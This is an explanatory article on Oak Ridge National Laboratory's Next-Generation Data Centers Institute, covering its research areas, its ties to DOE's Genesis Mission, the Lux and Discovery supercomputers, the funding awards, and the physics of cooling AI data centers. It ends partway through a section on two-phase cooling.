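# Oak Ridge's Next-Generation Data Centers Institute and the Genesis Mission

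## The institute and the problem it was set up to address

The Next-Generation Data Centers Institute (NGDCI) is an internal research institute of Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US Department of Energy (DOE) laboratory in Tennessee. It studies how to supply data centers with electricity, cool them, run them and protect them from attack, with a focus on those built for artificial intelligence (AI). ORNL announced the institute on February 26, 2026, in *Oak Ridge National Laboratory launches the Next-Generation Data Centers Institute*, and Collins (2026) reported it the next day in *ORNL Establishes Next Generation Data Centers Institute to Tackle AI Energy Demands*. The laboratory presents the institute as support for the Genesis Mission, a federal program begun in November 2025 to link DOE's computers, data and laboratories for AI-driven research.

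ORNL is one of 17 DOE national laboratories and, according to Hahne (2026), in *It's really a pretty beautiful relationship*, the largest of those working on science and energy. The UT-Oak Ridge Innovation Institute reports that the lab has more than 6,000 employees. The contractor UT-Battelle manages it for DOE's Office of Science. Its work includes neutron science, nuclear fission, computing and national security.

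Two of ORNL's facilities bear directly on data centers. One is Frontier, the world's first exascale supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations per second. The other is its own electricity network, a legacy of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. ORNL distributes power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, and "basically functions as its own utility", according to T&D World's *Advancing Energy Management with ORNL's Grid Research Innovation and Development Center* (2026). Researchers use part of this network, with its own energy sources, loads and batteries, to test complete systems for managing a grid, according to ORNL's *Grid* page.

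An "internal institute" organizes people and equipment that the laboratory already has. ORNL's descriptions mention no new building or separate legal body. The institute brings together researchers in energy technology, high-performance computing, cybersecurity and grid science, who would otherwise work in different parts of the laboratory, and gives outsiders one place to approach them. ORNL also calls it a "clearinghouse" for its research on connecting AI data centers to the grid. FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission* described it as a hub for other national laboratories, companies, utilities and states as well. In 2009 the laboratory similarly formed a Climate Change Science Institute to integrate its climate work, according to ORNL's *Hubs, Centers, and Institutes*.

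According to ORNL, the problem is that AI data centers are adding demand faster than the electricity system can comfortably absorb it. Data centers already use more than 4% of US electricity, and the forecasts ORNL has cited for 2030 range from nearly 10% to 17%. ORNL's *Next-Generation Data Centers Institute* page also lists water use, waste heat, the choice of sites and weak supply chains as strains. The laboratory's proposed answer rests on the hypothesis that a data center could help steady the grid, instead of burdening it, by coordinating its power supply, cooling and computing work. Much of the laboratory's research will have to test this hypothesis.

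Eric Masanet, an environmental scientist at UC Santa Barbara, told a House hearing two days before the launch that very few data center operators disclose their energy and water use, FedScoop reported. Analysts have to fill the gaps with assumptions, which is a reason to do some of the research at a public laboratory with its own large computer. However, Frontier is a scientific supercomputer, and findings from it may not apply to a commercial AI data center with different equipment and customers.

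### From the grid to a chip, and out as heat

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. Engineers measure it in watts, or for data centers in megawatts (MW), which are millions of watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A power company must size its lines and plants for the most megawatts its customers may draw at once, regardless of how many megawatt-hours they use over the year.

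Representative Emilia Sykes of Ohio told the same hearing that one data center in Akron can draw as much electricity as 63,000 homes. The average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts over the year, so the Akron site would draw roughly 75 MW.

Most of that power goes to processors, the chips that carry out calculations. AI computing relies heavily on graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. A top-end GPU can draw about a kilowatt. A server is a computer that holds one or more processors along with memory and network connections. Servers sit in racks, metal cabinets roughly as tall as a person. Packing more processors into a rack shortens the connections between them but concentrates the heat.

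These machines train AI models and run them. Training passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, to improve its outputs. Running a finished model, called inference, means computing a response to new input. A big training job keeps thousands of processors working in step, so their power use can rise and fall together. Inference is spread over many smaller jobs and varies with user demand.

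ORNL said in its launch announcement that training one large language model, the type of AI model that generates text, can consume hundreds of megawatt-hours. That is modest by 2026 standards. A 75 MW data center at full power uses 300 MWh in four hours, and large training runs last weeks.

The data center gets its electricity from the grid, the network of power plants, lines and substations that connects producers with customers. A utility is a company or public body that supplies electricity to the customers in an area. The grid's wires store very little energy, so operators must constantly balance generation and consumption. A customer drawing tens or hundreds of megawatts can disturb that balance by abruptly changing its demand.

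The grid carries mostly alternating current (AC), which reverses direction many times a second. AC became the standard largely because a transformer, which consists of coils of wire around an iron core, can raise or lower its voltage cheaply. High voltage suits long distances because the same power then needs less current, which wastes less energy heating the line. Processors and batteries run on direct current (DC), which flows one way, so the grid's AC must be converted before it reaches them.

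In a conventional data center, electricity changes voltage and switches between AC and DC more than once before it reaches the processor. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage from transmission level, and others near or inside the building lower it again to a few hundred volts. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a set of batteries and converters that keeps the computers running until backup generators start. In a common design, this equipment converts AC to DC, which can charge the batteries, and then back to AC. Power supplies in the servers or racks convert it to DC again, and small converters beside the processor reduce it to about one volt. Each step loses some energy as heat.

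The processor turns almost all of the remaining electricity into heat too, because computing does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. A 75 MW data center therefore gives off about 75 MW of heat. Air or liquid picks up the heat at the chips, and fans, pumps and heat exchangers move it to outdoor equipment, which in many places releases it by evaporating water. The fans and pumps also use electricity.

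Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the usual measure of this overhead:

$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total energy the facility uses}}{\text{energy its computing equipment uses}}$$

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. If the computers use 100 MWh and cooling, power conversion and lighting use another 20 MWh, the PUE is 1.2. The ratio also determines how much computing a limited grid connection can support. With 100 MW available and a steady PUE of 1.5, about 67 MW reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.1, about 91 MW reaches them without a new power line.

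PUE does not count water or measure how much useful computing each megawatt-hour produces. Operators commonly measure computing energy where electricity enters the equipment, so it includes losses in a server's own power supply and fans. A more efficient power supply inside the server could therefore cut total energy use but make the PUE slightly worse, because the denominator, computing energy, would shrink while the pumps and lights outside the server used nearly as much energy as before.

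At the launch, ORNL wrote that the energy and water use its cooling research aims to reduce can account for 40% to 60% of a data center's total energy. By the PUE formula, a data center that used 40% of its energy for cooling would have a PUE of at least 1.67, and one that used 60% would have a PUE of at least 2.5. Some data centers do have PUEs that high, but the large cloud companies report fleet averages below 1.2. A new, well-run data center has much less cooling energy left to save than the 40% to 60% range suggests.

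### Six research areas, then eight

ORNL launched the institute with six research areas. Its page for the institute lists eight, which the table below compares with the route the electricity takes.

| Research area | Among the six at launch? | Where it applies | Work that ORNL describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal management | Yes | From the chip to the outdoors | Liquid cooling, heat recovery, lower water use |
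| Power systems architecture | Yes | From the incoming supply to the server | DC distribution, new power electronics, energy storage |
| Grid integration | Yes | Where the site meets the grid | Automatic controls and coordination of demand |
| Operations and load management | Yes | The computing jobs and their timing | Software that adjusts workloads, cooling and power together |
| Security by design | Yes, as "security" | Equipment, software and networks along the whole route | Protection designed in from the start, secure communications |
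| Integrated systems modeling | Yes | The whole route and the economy around it | Forecasts and decision tools for states, utilities and industry |
| Lab as a testbed | No | ORNL's own campus | Trials of cooling, power and control technology |
| Supply chain and critical materials | No | The manufacture of the equipment | Materials for heat transfer and power electronics |

The liquid cooling in the first row includes direct-to-chip systems, which bring the liquid to a plate mounted on the processor, and two-phase cooling, in which a liquid boils at the hot surface and carries heat away as vapor. Power electronics are semiconductor devices that switch and convert electricity. Under security, ORNL plans to extend cyber-informed engineering and "quantum-safe" communications into data centers. Cyber-informed engineering is the practice of designing physical equipment so that a digital attack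 can do only limited damage, and quantum-safe communications are meant to stay secret even from someone with a powerful quantum computer.

The areas overlap considerably. Suppose the grid runs short of power on a hot afternoon and a data center operator wants to help by postponing some training work. The utility has to send a signal (grid integration), software has to choose which jobs can wait (operations and load management), and the cooling system has to adjust as heat output falls, without letting temperatures swing (thermal management). An attacker who forged the signal could raise or lower a very large customer's power use at will. Improving one area alone may achieve little, which is the better argument for an institute that cuts across departments.

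The two additions on the later list, the testbed and the supply chain, probably did not mark a change of plan. FedScoop mentioned both in its report on the launch. At the time, ORNL also named its testbeds, including a campus microgrid (a small power network that researchers can manage as a unit), among the laboratory's strengths. When ORNL later announced the institute's director, it gave a different list of seven areas, which omits both additions and includes "decision sciences" without explaining the term. The headings seem to be a loose grouping of work at the laboratory rather than separate programs with their own staff.

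Much of that work predates the institute. ORNL's *Transforming the Future of Grid Research* describes the Grid Research Innovation and Development Center (GRID-C), an existing facility where researchers build and test anything from a single power switch to a design for a local grid. GRID-C can test real hardware at up to 13,800 volts, according to T&D World. At the launch, ORNL said the institute would draw on MEGA-DC, an existing tool for weighing the costs and benefits of the grid upgrades that data centers require.

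ORNL has since added ExaDigiT to the list. It is a digital twin of a supercomputer, a computer model fed with measurements from the real facility so that engineers can try a change before making it. The institute will also use hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a real device runs while connected to a simulated system. Engineers can then test a converter against a simulated grid failure without cutting power to a real neighborhood. These existing resources give the institute a head start, but a result from GRID-C or ExaDigiT does not by itself show what the institute has added.

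According to the launch announcement, the institute was to concentrate in the near term on technology for reliably running two new machines that ORNL was preparing, the AI cluster Lux and the flagship supercomputer Discovery. ORNL planned to deploy Lux in early 2026 for work on problems such as fusion, new materials and the grid.

### The February workshop

ORNL held its *Next-Gen Data Centers Power + Security Workshop* on February 17–19, 2026, the week before the launch. The workshop's stated aims were to inform the "emerging" institute, define what research the field needs, connect work on power electronics with work on cybersecurity, and find partners who could take inventions from the laboratory into industry. It had four technical tracks: power system architecture, grid integration and load management, critical materials and supply chain, and security.

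The ORNL agenda had no track on cooling, but it included 15 minutes for Kashif Nawaz, who heads the laboratory's building technologies research, to summarize two other workshops, one of them on refrigerants.

The first day took place on ORNL's main campus and the second at its Hardin Valley campus in Knoxville, where GRID-C is. Michael Pesin of DOE's Office of Electricity gave the opening keynote. Five panels followed over the two days, with a mix of customers, suppliers and power companies:

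- The panel on the grid had speakers from NVIDIA, from the utilities Southern Company and TVA, and from the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body. Tom King of ORNL moderated it.
- Indium Corporation, the cable maker Southwire, Schneider Electric and S&P Global discussed supply chains and materials.
- Four equipment companies, Amperesand, Eaton, Delta Electronics and Infineon, took up the design of power systems inside data centers.
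- A panel on powering data centers included T5 Data Centers, DRG Solutions and Jim Rogers of ORNL.
- On security, ORNL's own specialists sat with speakers from TVA, the firm GSIS and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another DOE laboratory.

Breakout groups on the grid, security and supply chains then had an hour to discuss the state of the art, the direction of industry and the remaining technical gaps. Over a working lunch, participants were to turn the answers into priorities for DOE and its laboratories, with a view to future funding calls, pilot projects and public-private partnerships. The organizers planned facility tours in four groups of about 15 to 20, so they seem to have expected 60 to 80 people. The third day was for optional sightseeing, including the laboratory's historic Graphite Reactor.

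The working sessions ended eight days before ORNL announced the institute, so they probably did little to shape its research areas. The four tracks already resembled the list that the laboratory then published. The sessions could still have influenced which projects come first within each area. The agenda provided for a follow-up timeline and a plan for a workshop report.

### Director, supporters and commitments

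Tom King, who moderated the grid panel, became the institute's director after the launch. He was appointed by October 20, 2026, when a listing of press releases included *King named director of ORNL’s Next-Generation Data Centers Institute*. At the launch, King had spoken for the institute as the laboratory's "grid infrastructure crosscut lead", a post that coordinates grid research across departments.

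King is a specialist in electricity. He has held leadership posts at ORNL for more than 20 years, including director of its Grid Infrastructure Program and, according to his ORNL biography, its Sustainable Electricity Program. In 2012 he took a joint role with the University of Tennessee as director of industry and innovation at CURENT, a federally funded research center for monitoring and controlling the grid over wide areas. He has recently been on assignment to DOE as an adviser on grid deployment. Before joining ORNL, he managed programs at DOE and worked for companies in fossil-fuel power generation. His degrees are in mechanical engineering, materials engineering and business.

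The choice fits an institute that has so far leaned toward the energy side of the laboratory. Robert Wagner, ORNL's associate director for energy science and technology, spoke for the institute at its launch and again when King was appointed. In the appointment announcement, ORNL quoted Wagner as expecting King to speed up the commercialization of the laboratory's inventions.

Four companies endorsed the institute in the launch announcement, and all four sell things that AI data centers buy.

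AMD supplies processors for ORNL's Lux. Its executive Forrest Norrod said the company was already working with the laboratory to design chips and whole systems together, so that they use power more efficiently and put less stress on the grid. NVIDIA, AMD's main rival in AI processors, has a similar relationship with Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. DOE's Solstice system there is planned to have 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs, and the smaller Equinox another 10,000, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. Ian Buck of NVIDIA pointed to two decades of work with Oak Ridge and other national laboratories.

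Carrier sells cooling and energy-management equipment. Hakan Yilmaz, who leads its energy business, said Carrier looked forward to collaborating on cooling and waste-heat recovery. ORNL disclosed that Yilmaz also sits on one of its advisory committees. Nathan Blom, who heads the liquid-cooling business at the chemical company Chemours, called advanced thermal management such as two-phase liquid cooling "no longer optional".

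These statements are good evidence that suppliers want to work with ORNL, but weak evidence on technical questions, since Chemours has an obvious interest in two-phase cooling and AMD in more efficient processors. None of the four companies is a utility or mainly a data center operator, although both sent speakers to the workshop. Support from utilities and operators would be better evidence that the institute's ideas are practical, because they would have to buy the new equipment and deal with its faults.

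None of the four statements mentions a contract or a sum of money, and neither do the launch announcement, the institute's page or the announcement of King's appointment. Those three documents give no budget, number of staff or signed agreement with a partner. They also set no measurable target for the institute, such as a PUE to reach or a number of megawatts to make flexible by a certain year. Their only quantified goal, to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade, belongs to the Genesis Mission.

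## The Genesis Mission and the institute's place in it

On November 24, 2025, DOE set the Genesis Mission's goal of doubling "the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade" in a press release, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). President Trump created the mission the same day by signing Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which sets no numerical target for research. The press release does not explain how DOE would measure productivity, so it may be hard to tell in 2035 whether the program has succeeded.

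### What the order requires

The order's main instruction to the secretary of energy is to build an American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that would give researchers supercomputers, secure cloud computing, federal datasets and AI models trained for particular sciences. It would also include AI agents (programs that plan and carry out a task in several steps) and laboratories where AI directs the experiments. A chemist might, for example, have an agent search for promising catalysts, test the best candidates in a simulation and send a few to a robotic laboratory. The measurements would go back into the model to improve the next search.

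Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the work inside DOE. Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, leads the program overall and coordinates the other agencies. As the order allows, Wright handed the program to Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science.

The order gave the secretary a series of deadlines, counted in days from the signing:

| Deadline | Date | Task |
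|---|---|---|
| 60 days | January 23, 2026 | Propose at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 days | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing resources available from government and industry |
| 120 days | March 24, 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add others |
| 240 days | July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 270 days | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
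| 1 year | November 24, 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

Some of these duties are only weakly binding. Wright only had to "seek to demonstrate" the platform by the August deadline, and only as far as funding allowed. The order provided no money, since Congress controls appropriations. The annual report is the closest thing to a test of results, because it must cover measurable scientific advances and prototypes as well as the platform's status.

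The order mentions neither ORNL nor data centers. Its six named priority fields include nuclear energy, semiconductors and critical materials, but not the electricity grid. It comes closest to the institute's subject in the 90-day task, which also required Wright to look for "infrastructure enhancements" that could support the platform's computing. Data centers became a research subject of the program only when DOE drew up its list of challenges.

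### Data centers among the 26 challenges

DOE published 26 challenges on February 12, 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). Their subjects include fusion power, quantum algorithms, particle accelerators and nuclear weapons. For each one, DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets out the problem, how AI might help, why DOE is suited to the work and what the country would gain.

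The eleventh is "Securing U.S. Leadership in Data Centers". DOE argues that the United States can win the AI race only by speeding up work on "developing and deploying new data center technologies and energy management strategies". The country has to do this while "ensuring secure, reliable, and affordable energy for consumers".

DOE proposes to "rapidly de-risk advanced data center technologies and their grid integration" by combining AI, digital twins and "cyber-physical testbeds", where researchers test software together with the physical equipment it controls. A detailed simulation of a cooling system or power network is often too slow to run in real time. An AI model trained on many runs of the simulation can approximate its results much faster, so a digital twin could run in real time and engineers could "explore millions of deployment scenarios". But such a model can be badly wrong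 about conditions unlike those in its training data. Testbeds are useful partly because they can expose these errors before a utility or data center operator relies on the results.

DOE justifies its role in this work by citing its ability to bring data center operators and utilities together and its laboratories' expertise in "both load flexibility and computing". Load flexibility is a customer's ability to cut or shift its electricity use when the grid is short of power. The only existing center that DOE names is the Center of Expertise for Data Center Energy at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. DOE does not mention ORNL in this challenge, although it cites the laboratory's High Flux Isotope Reactor under nuclear energy.

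The institute's research areas nevertheless fit the challenge closely. Both include digital twins, testbeds, grid integration and flexible computing. ORNL opened its workshop on data center power five days after DOE published the list and launched the institute nine days after that. It must have begun preparing before the list came out, so it either knew what the list would include or had chosen the same subjects independently.

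DOE attached no number to the data center challenge, so nobody can say how to measure whether the country has secured its leadership in data centers. The grid and nuclear challenges do have numerical targets. For the grid, DOE wants decisions 20 to 100 times faster and an improvement of at least 10% in the cost and reliability of electricity. For nuclear power, it wants to at least double the speed of deployment and cut operating costs by more than half. Those targets may prove unrealistic, but an outsider can check whether they are met.

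### Money and awards

DOE made its first large Genesis investments in December 2025, before it published the challenges. They totaled more than $320 million, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The recipients included the American Science Cloud, which is to make DOE's scientific data usable for AI, and ModCon, a consortium that is to build AI models for science and engineering. Another 14 projects concerned robotics and automated laboratories, according to DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*.

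An open competition followed on March 17, 2026, with $293 million available. Small teams could apply for nine-month Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications*. Phase II was for larger teams. The competition covered 17 topics drawn from the 26 challenges and four that cut across them, according to DOE's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026).

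Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission* lists data centers as topic 10. In an update for applicants, DOE ruled out Phase II applications in two of the topic's focus areas, 10-A and 10-B. A team applying in either area could therefore win at most $750,000, which would pay for software and a modest experiment but hardly for a new megawatt-scale power system.

On July 22, DOE announced that it had selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest award, $60 million over three years, is for Prometheus, which aims to use AI to design, license and build nuclear reactors faster. Idaho National Laboratory leads the project, and ORNL is a partner.

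DOE gave no total for the round, but it can be estimated from the advertised award sizes. The University of Texas at Austin's *Department of Energy's New AI-for-Science 'Genesis Mission' Awards Funding* reported that Prometheus was the only Phase II award at that point, so the other 277 should all be Phase I. Together those would cost between $139 million and $208 million, and the whole round roughly $200 million to $270 million. The rest of the $293 million could go to further Phase II awards, which the university said were on the way. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Projects* page now lists two Phase II projects, one on scientific software and one on underground resources.

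Also on July 22, the White House announced $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026). This is about 17 times the money in the competition, so it cannot be the value of the 278 projects, although news reports tended to put the two numbers side by side. Microsoft separately pledged $60 million, two-thirds of it in credits for its cloud and AI services, according to Burt's *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (2026).

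Even the smaller sum was not final in July. DOE warned that selection only began negotiations, and that it could cancel them for any reason. It plans a second competition with revised topics in fiscal year 2027.

#### Awards for data center research

ORNL leads nine of the 278 projects, and none of the nine is about powering or cooling data centers. In *Department of Energy selects ORNL to lead nine Genesis Mission projects*, the laboratory describes two projects on fusion, three on water and soil, and the others on rare earth deposits, AI models for manufacturing, computer networks and low-energy computing.

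The low-energy computing project comes closest to the institute's purpose. Prasanna Date's team will work on neuromorphic computing, in which circuits loosely imitate nerve cells and communicate in brief pulses. These circuits save electricity because they can stay mostly idle between pulses. If the approach worked for large AI models, it would reduce the electricity demand that the institute is trying to manage, but a nine-month project on scientific data is far from achieving that.

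Only two project titles in DOE's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026) mention data centers. Rohan Basu Roy of the University of Utah leads "Dispatchable Data Centers", which is about shifting computing work to suit the grid. Ján Drgona of Johns Hopkins University leads "From Chip to Chiller", which is about AI agents that manage cooling. At Phase I rates, the two projects together would receive at most $1.5 million.

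ORNL could be a partner in either one. It has a part in 32 projects led by other institutions, and DOE lists only the lead institution for each project. ORNL leads none of the data center projects awarded in July, though some of its researchers may be working on one.

The Phase I teams could not finish by December 2026, because even a project that started on the day of the announcement would run until April 2027. The achievements DOE features on its challenges page come largely from work that was already under way at the laboratories. For instance, Sandia National Laboratories' MALA software, which calculates the electronic structure of some materials more than 5,000 times faster than the standard method, won an industry award in 2023, two years before the program began. A new computer at Oak Ridge is a clearer product of the Genesis period.

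### Lux and Discovery

DOE announced the Lux and Discovery computers on October 27, 2025, four weeks before Trump signed the order. They were to cost more than $1 billion in public and private money, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). The department has since made both computers part of the Genesis Mission.

Lux has more than 4,000 AMD MI355X GPUs in over 500 servers, with eight GPUs in each. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the ORNL center that runs the laboratory's supercomputers, calls it an "SI+HPC" system. HPC is high-performance computing, and SI stands for "Super Intelligence", a term that DOE and ORNL now often use where they used to write AI. DOE had announced Lux as an AI cluster with the same model of GPU, so the new name does not reflect a change in hardware.

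Lux's speed depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. Scientific simulations usually store each number in 64 bits, and at that precision Lux can in theory reach 317 petaflops, or 317 quadrillion calculations per second. AI models can use much less precise numbers. With 8-bit numbers for training, Lux's theoretical speed is 20 exaflops, about 63 times higher, and it doubles with 4-bit numbers for inference.

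Lux entered the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 14th place on November 16, 2026, at 220.79 petaflops. The ranking uses a 64-bit test, in which Lux reached about 70% of its theoretical speed. The ranking is a fair way to compare machines for simulation work but a poor guide to how Lux compares with them at training AI.

#### Who may use Lux

AMD is paying part of the cost of Lux in return for computing time. The machine provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, about 80% of what 500 nodes would supply running nonstop. A node-hour is one server in use for one hour. Half of the time goes to the Genesis Mission and the rest to paying users, including AMD, which will develop and test its products on Lux and bring in other customers.

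A customer has to buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to keep about 40 nodes busy. The paid half has room for only five such commitments at once, even if AMD takes none of it for itself. DOE gets a large AI machine sooner and for less public money, but researchers on the Genesis Mission can count on only half of it.

Speed was the main argument for the deal. DOE said joint investment would cut the time to set up a supercomputer "from years to months" and promised Lux for early 2026. In July 2026 technicians were still installing it, and StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* gave October as the expected start for funded projects. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported on November 20 that it was live. Lux missed its first date by more than half a year, but it entered the Top500 less than 13 months after the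 announcement.

#### What comes next

Discovery is due in 2028. DOE chose it through a conventional competition, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) will build it around a later generation of AMD processors, the "Venice" CPU and the MI430X GPU. A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose chip that directs a computer's work. DOE expects Discovery to combine simulation and AI with quantum computing. It also expects the machine to far outperform Frontier, ORNL's current flagship, but its announcement includes no speed figure.

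The institute is interested in the two computers as things to study. Frontier mostly runs scientific simulations, whereas Lux runs the training and inference jobs whose electricity use the institute wants to understand. But Lux is small. AMD rates each MI355X at 1.4 kilowatts, so 4,000 of them would draw about 5.6 MW, roughly a thirteenth of the Akron data center's demand. Measurements from Lux could show how AI jobs make power use rise and fall within a cluster, but not how a regional grid responds when the power use of a customer 10 or 100 times larger rises and falls in the same way.

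Discovery's delivery is still more than a year away, so ORNL has some time to test cooling and power equipment before the new machine needs it. It is uncertain how much the institute can still change, because DOE chose the supplier and the basic design before the institute existed.

### The link between institute and program

ORNL created the institute. The order did not require it or mention anything like it, and the published awards do not show that the Genesis Mission funds it. The December 2025 investments went to data, AI models and robotics, and ORNL leads no data center project from the July round. The institute could still receive Genesis money through one of the 32 partnerships or through funding DOE has not itemized.

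The evidence best fits the remaining possibility, that ORNL itself declared the institute aligned with the program. Even ORNL does not always present the two together. On its page *The Genesis Mission*, it does not include the institute among the four "core systems", which are Discovery, Lux, the American Science Cloud and ORNL's automated laboratories.

The institute's work is still connected to the Genesis Mission. Its first job is to help keep Lux and Discovery running reliably, and half of Lux's time belongs to the mission. Its longer-term research also addresses one of the 26 challenges, whoever pays for it. But it would be wrong to count any of the $5 billion as the institute's budget, and a cut to the mission would not necessarily close the institute. Utilities and data center companies would have the same problems with power and cooling, and ORNL would still have its laboratories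 for studying them.

### Data center work at other laboratories

Several other DOE laboratories also work on parts of this subject. Berkeley's center is the most direct counterpart, since DOE already supports it and cites its datasets on data center energy use. ORNL can measure one large computer in detail, but few commercial operators disclose how much energy they use, and ORNL cannot solve that problem on its own campus. Berkeley's data could help, and the center can compare many data centers.

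The overlap is greatest in grid testing. In the grid challenge, DOE names two testbeds: the Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex at Idaho National Laboratory and the Advanced Research on Integrated Energy Systems (ARIES) platform at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. DOE does not mention ORNL's GRID-C there, which also tests grid equipment. A company that wants to know how a new converter behaves during a grid fault may therefore have a choice of federal laboratories.

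Despite this position, neither Idaho nor NLR leads a Genesis award for data centers. Idaho's Prometheus is a reactor project, though it could eventually supply data centers with nuclear power. NLR leads four projects, on vibration, semiconductors, clouds and fuel cells, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies' *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington State has an award closer to the institute's work. Marcelo Elizondo leads a project there to speed up electromagnetic transient analysis with AI, for grids where demand is growing rapidly. This analysis tracks voltage and current over tiny fractions of a second. Engineers need it to see whether the power electronics in a large data center will ride through a disturbance or suddenly disconnect. Detailed calculations for a big network are slow, so speeding them up would directly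 help ORNL's research on grid integration.

ORNL's advantage is having a large AI computer, a campus power network and GRID-C under the same management. Its computers alone would not set it apart, since Argonne's planned Solstice system is to have about 25 times as many GPUs as ORNL's Lux.

DOE has not publicly named a lead laboratory for the data center challenge. Its page for the program features nine projects, each with a lead institution, but none of the projects is about data centers. To become a hub for the other laboratories, ORNL therefore needs them to be willing to share data and equipment with a laboratory that may compete with them for the next round of funding.

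## Removing heat from AI computers

ORNL has released detailed measurements of Frontier's electricity consumption and waste heat that other laboratories can use. *Energy dataset of Frontier supercomputer for waste heat recovery* describes them. The measurements show that Frontier needs very little electricity for cooling. However, its cooling towers evaporate a great deal of water, and its waste heat is too cool to warm most buildings directly.

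### From the chip to the outdoor air

Heat flows on its own only from something warmer to something cooler. An AI processor runs at about 80–90 °C, and outdoor air reaches about 40 °C on a very hot day, according to *Transformational Opportunity for AI Superiority through Thermal Energy Recovery (TOASTER)* (Kim, Diaz-Marin and Berquist, 2026). Each step in moving heat from the processor to the air uses up part of this temperature difference, because heat crosses metal or enters a liquid only if one side is hotter. If too little of the difference remains at the last step, the data center needs refrigeration.

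In an air-cooled data center, heat passes from the chip into a metal block with thin fins, and fans in the server blow air across them. A coil carrying cold water then cools the warm air before it returns to the servers. Air picks up heat so poorly that it has to reach the servers cool, often at 20–25 °C. On a warm day, the water that cools this air is colder than the air outside, so it cannot release its heat there. A chiller solves this problem by compressing a refrigerant vapor until it is hotter than the outdoor air. The vapor gives up its heat, condenses, and then expands and turns cold again. The compressor often uses more electricity than any other part of the cooling system.

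Engineers calculate how much air or water they need from a heat balance:

$$Q = m \cdot c \cdot \Delta T$$

Here Q is the heat to remove, in kilowatts, and m is the mass of coolant that flows past each second. The specific heat, c, is the energy that warms one kilogram of the coolant by 1 °C, and ΔT is the coolant's rise in temperature. Suppose a rack gives off 120 kW and the water passing through it warms by 10 °C. Water has a specific heat of about 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so the rack needs

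$$m = \frac{120}{4.18 \times 10} \approx 2.9 \text{ kilograms of water a second}$$

A pipe about 4 cm wide can carry that much water. Air has about a quarter of water's specific heat and takes up far more room per kilogram, so the same rack would need about 10 cubic meters of air a second, moving through its front at roughly 30 km/h. A load of 120 kW is no longer extreme. Kim and colleagues mark that figure, once the goal of a federal cooling program, as "obsolete".

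#### Cold plates and immersion

A cold plate is a metal block with narrow channels inside, mounted on the processor. Liquid flows through the channels, picks up heat and leaves through a hose to a coolant distribution unit, which contains a pump and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the heat through thin metal walls into the building's water, which carries it outdoors. The two liquids never mix. In many data centers, cold plates cover only the processors, and fans still cool the memory, power supplies and network equipment.

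In immersion cooling, technicians lower whole servers into a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity, so the servers need no fans. In a single-phase tank, the liquid stays liquid, and a pump circulates it through a heat exchanger. In a two-phase tank, it boils on the hot chips. The vapor rises to a water-cooled coil under the lid, condenses and drips back, so the fluid needs no pump.

#### Why boiling needs less flow

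A boiling liquid absorbs heat without getting hotter, because the energy goes into turning liquid into vapor. The heat balance then becomes

$$Q = m \cdot x \cdot L$$

where L is the latent heat, the energy needed to boil one kilogram, and x is the fraction of the liquid that boils. R-134a, a common refrigerant, has a latent heat of about 160 kilojoules per kilogram at 40 °C. If all of it boiled, the 120 kW rack would need only 0.75 kilograms a second.

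Designers do not let all the refrigerant boil, because a surface that runs dry quickly overheats. If half boils, the rack needs 1.5 kilograms a second, compared with about 8 if the refrigerant stayed liquid and warmed by 10 °C. The reduction is smaller compared with water, about half in this example, because water is an unusually good coolant even without boiling.

Boiling also keeps the coolant at nearly the same temperature from the first chip in a row to the last. The chips can therefore stay cool enough with less pumping and warmer water in the building's pipes, an advantage the University of Maryland (2026) reports for its own designs. Two-phase cooling can also handle very concentrated heat. Ozguc, Wang and colleagues report that experimenters have removed about a kilowatt per square centimeter, but they also note that coolant may divide unevenly among the many parallel channels in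 a server rack. A channel that boils hard fills with vapor, which resists the flow and can leave the hottest chip with too little liquid.

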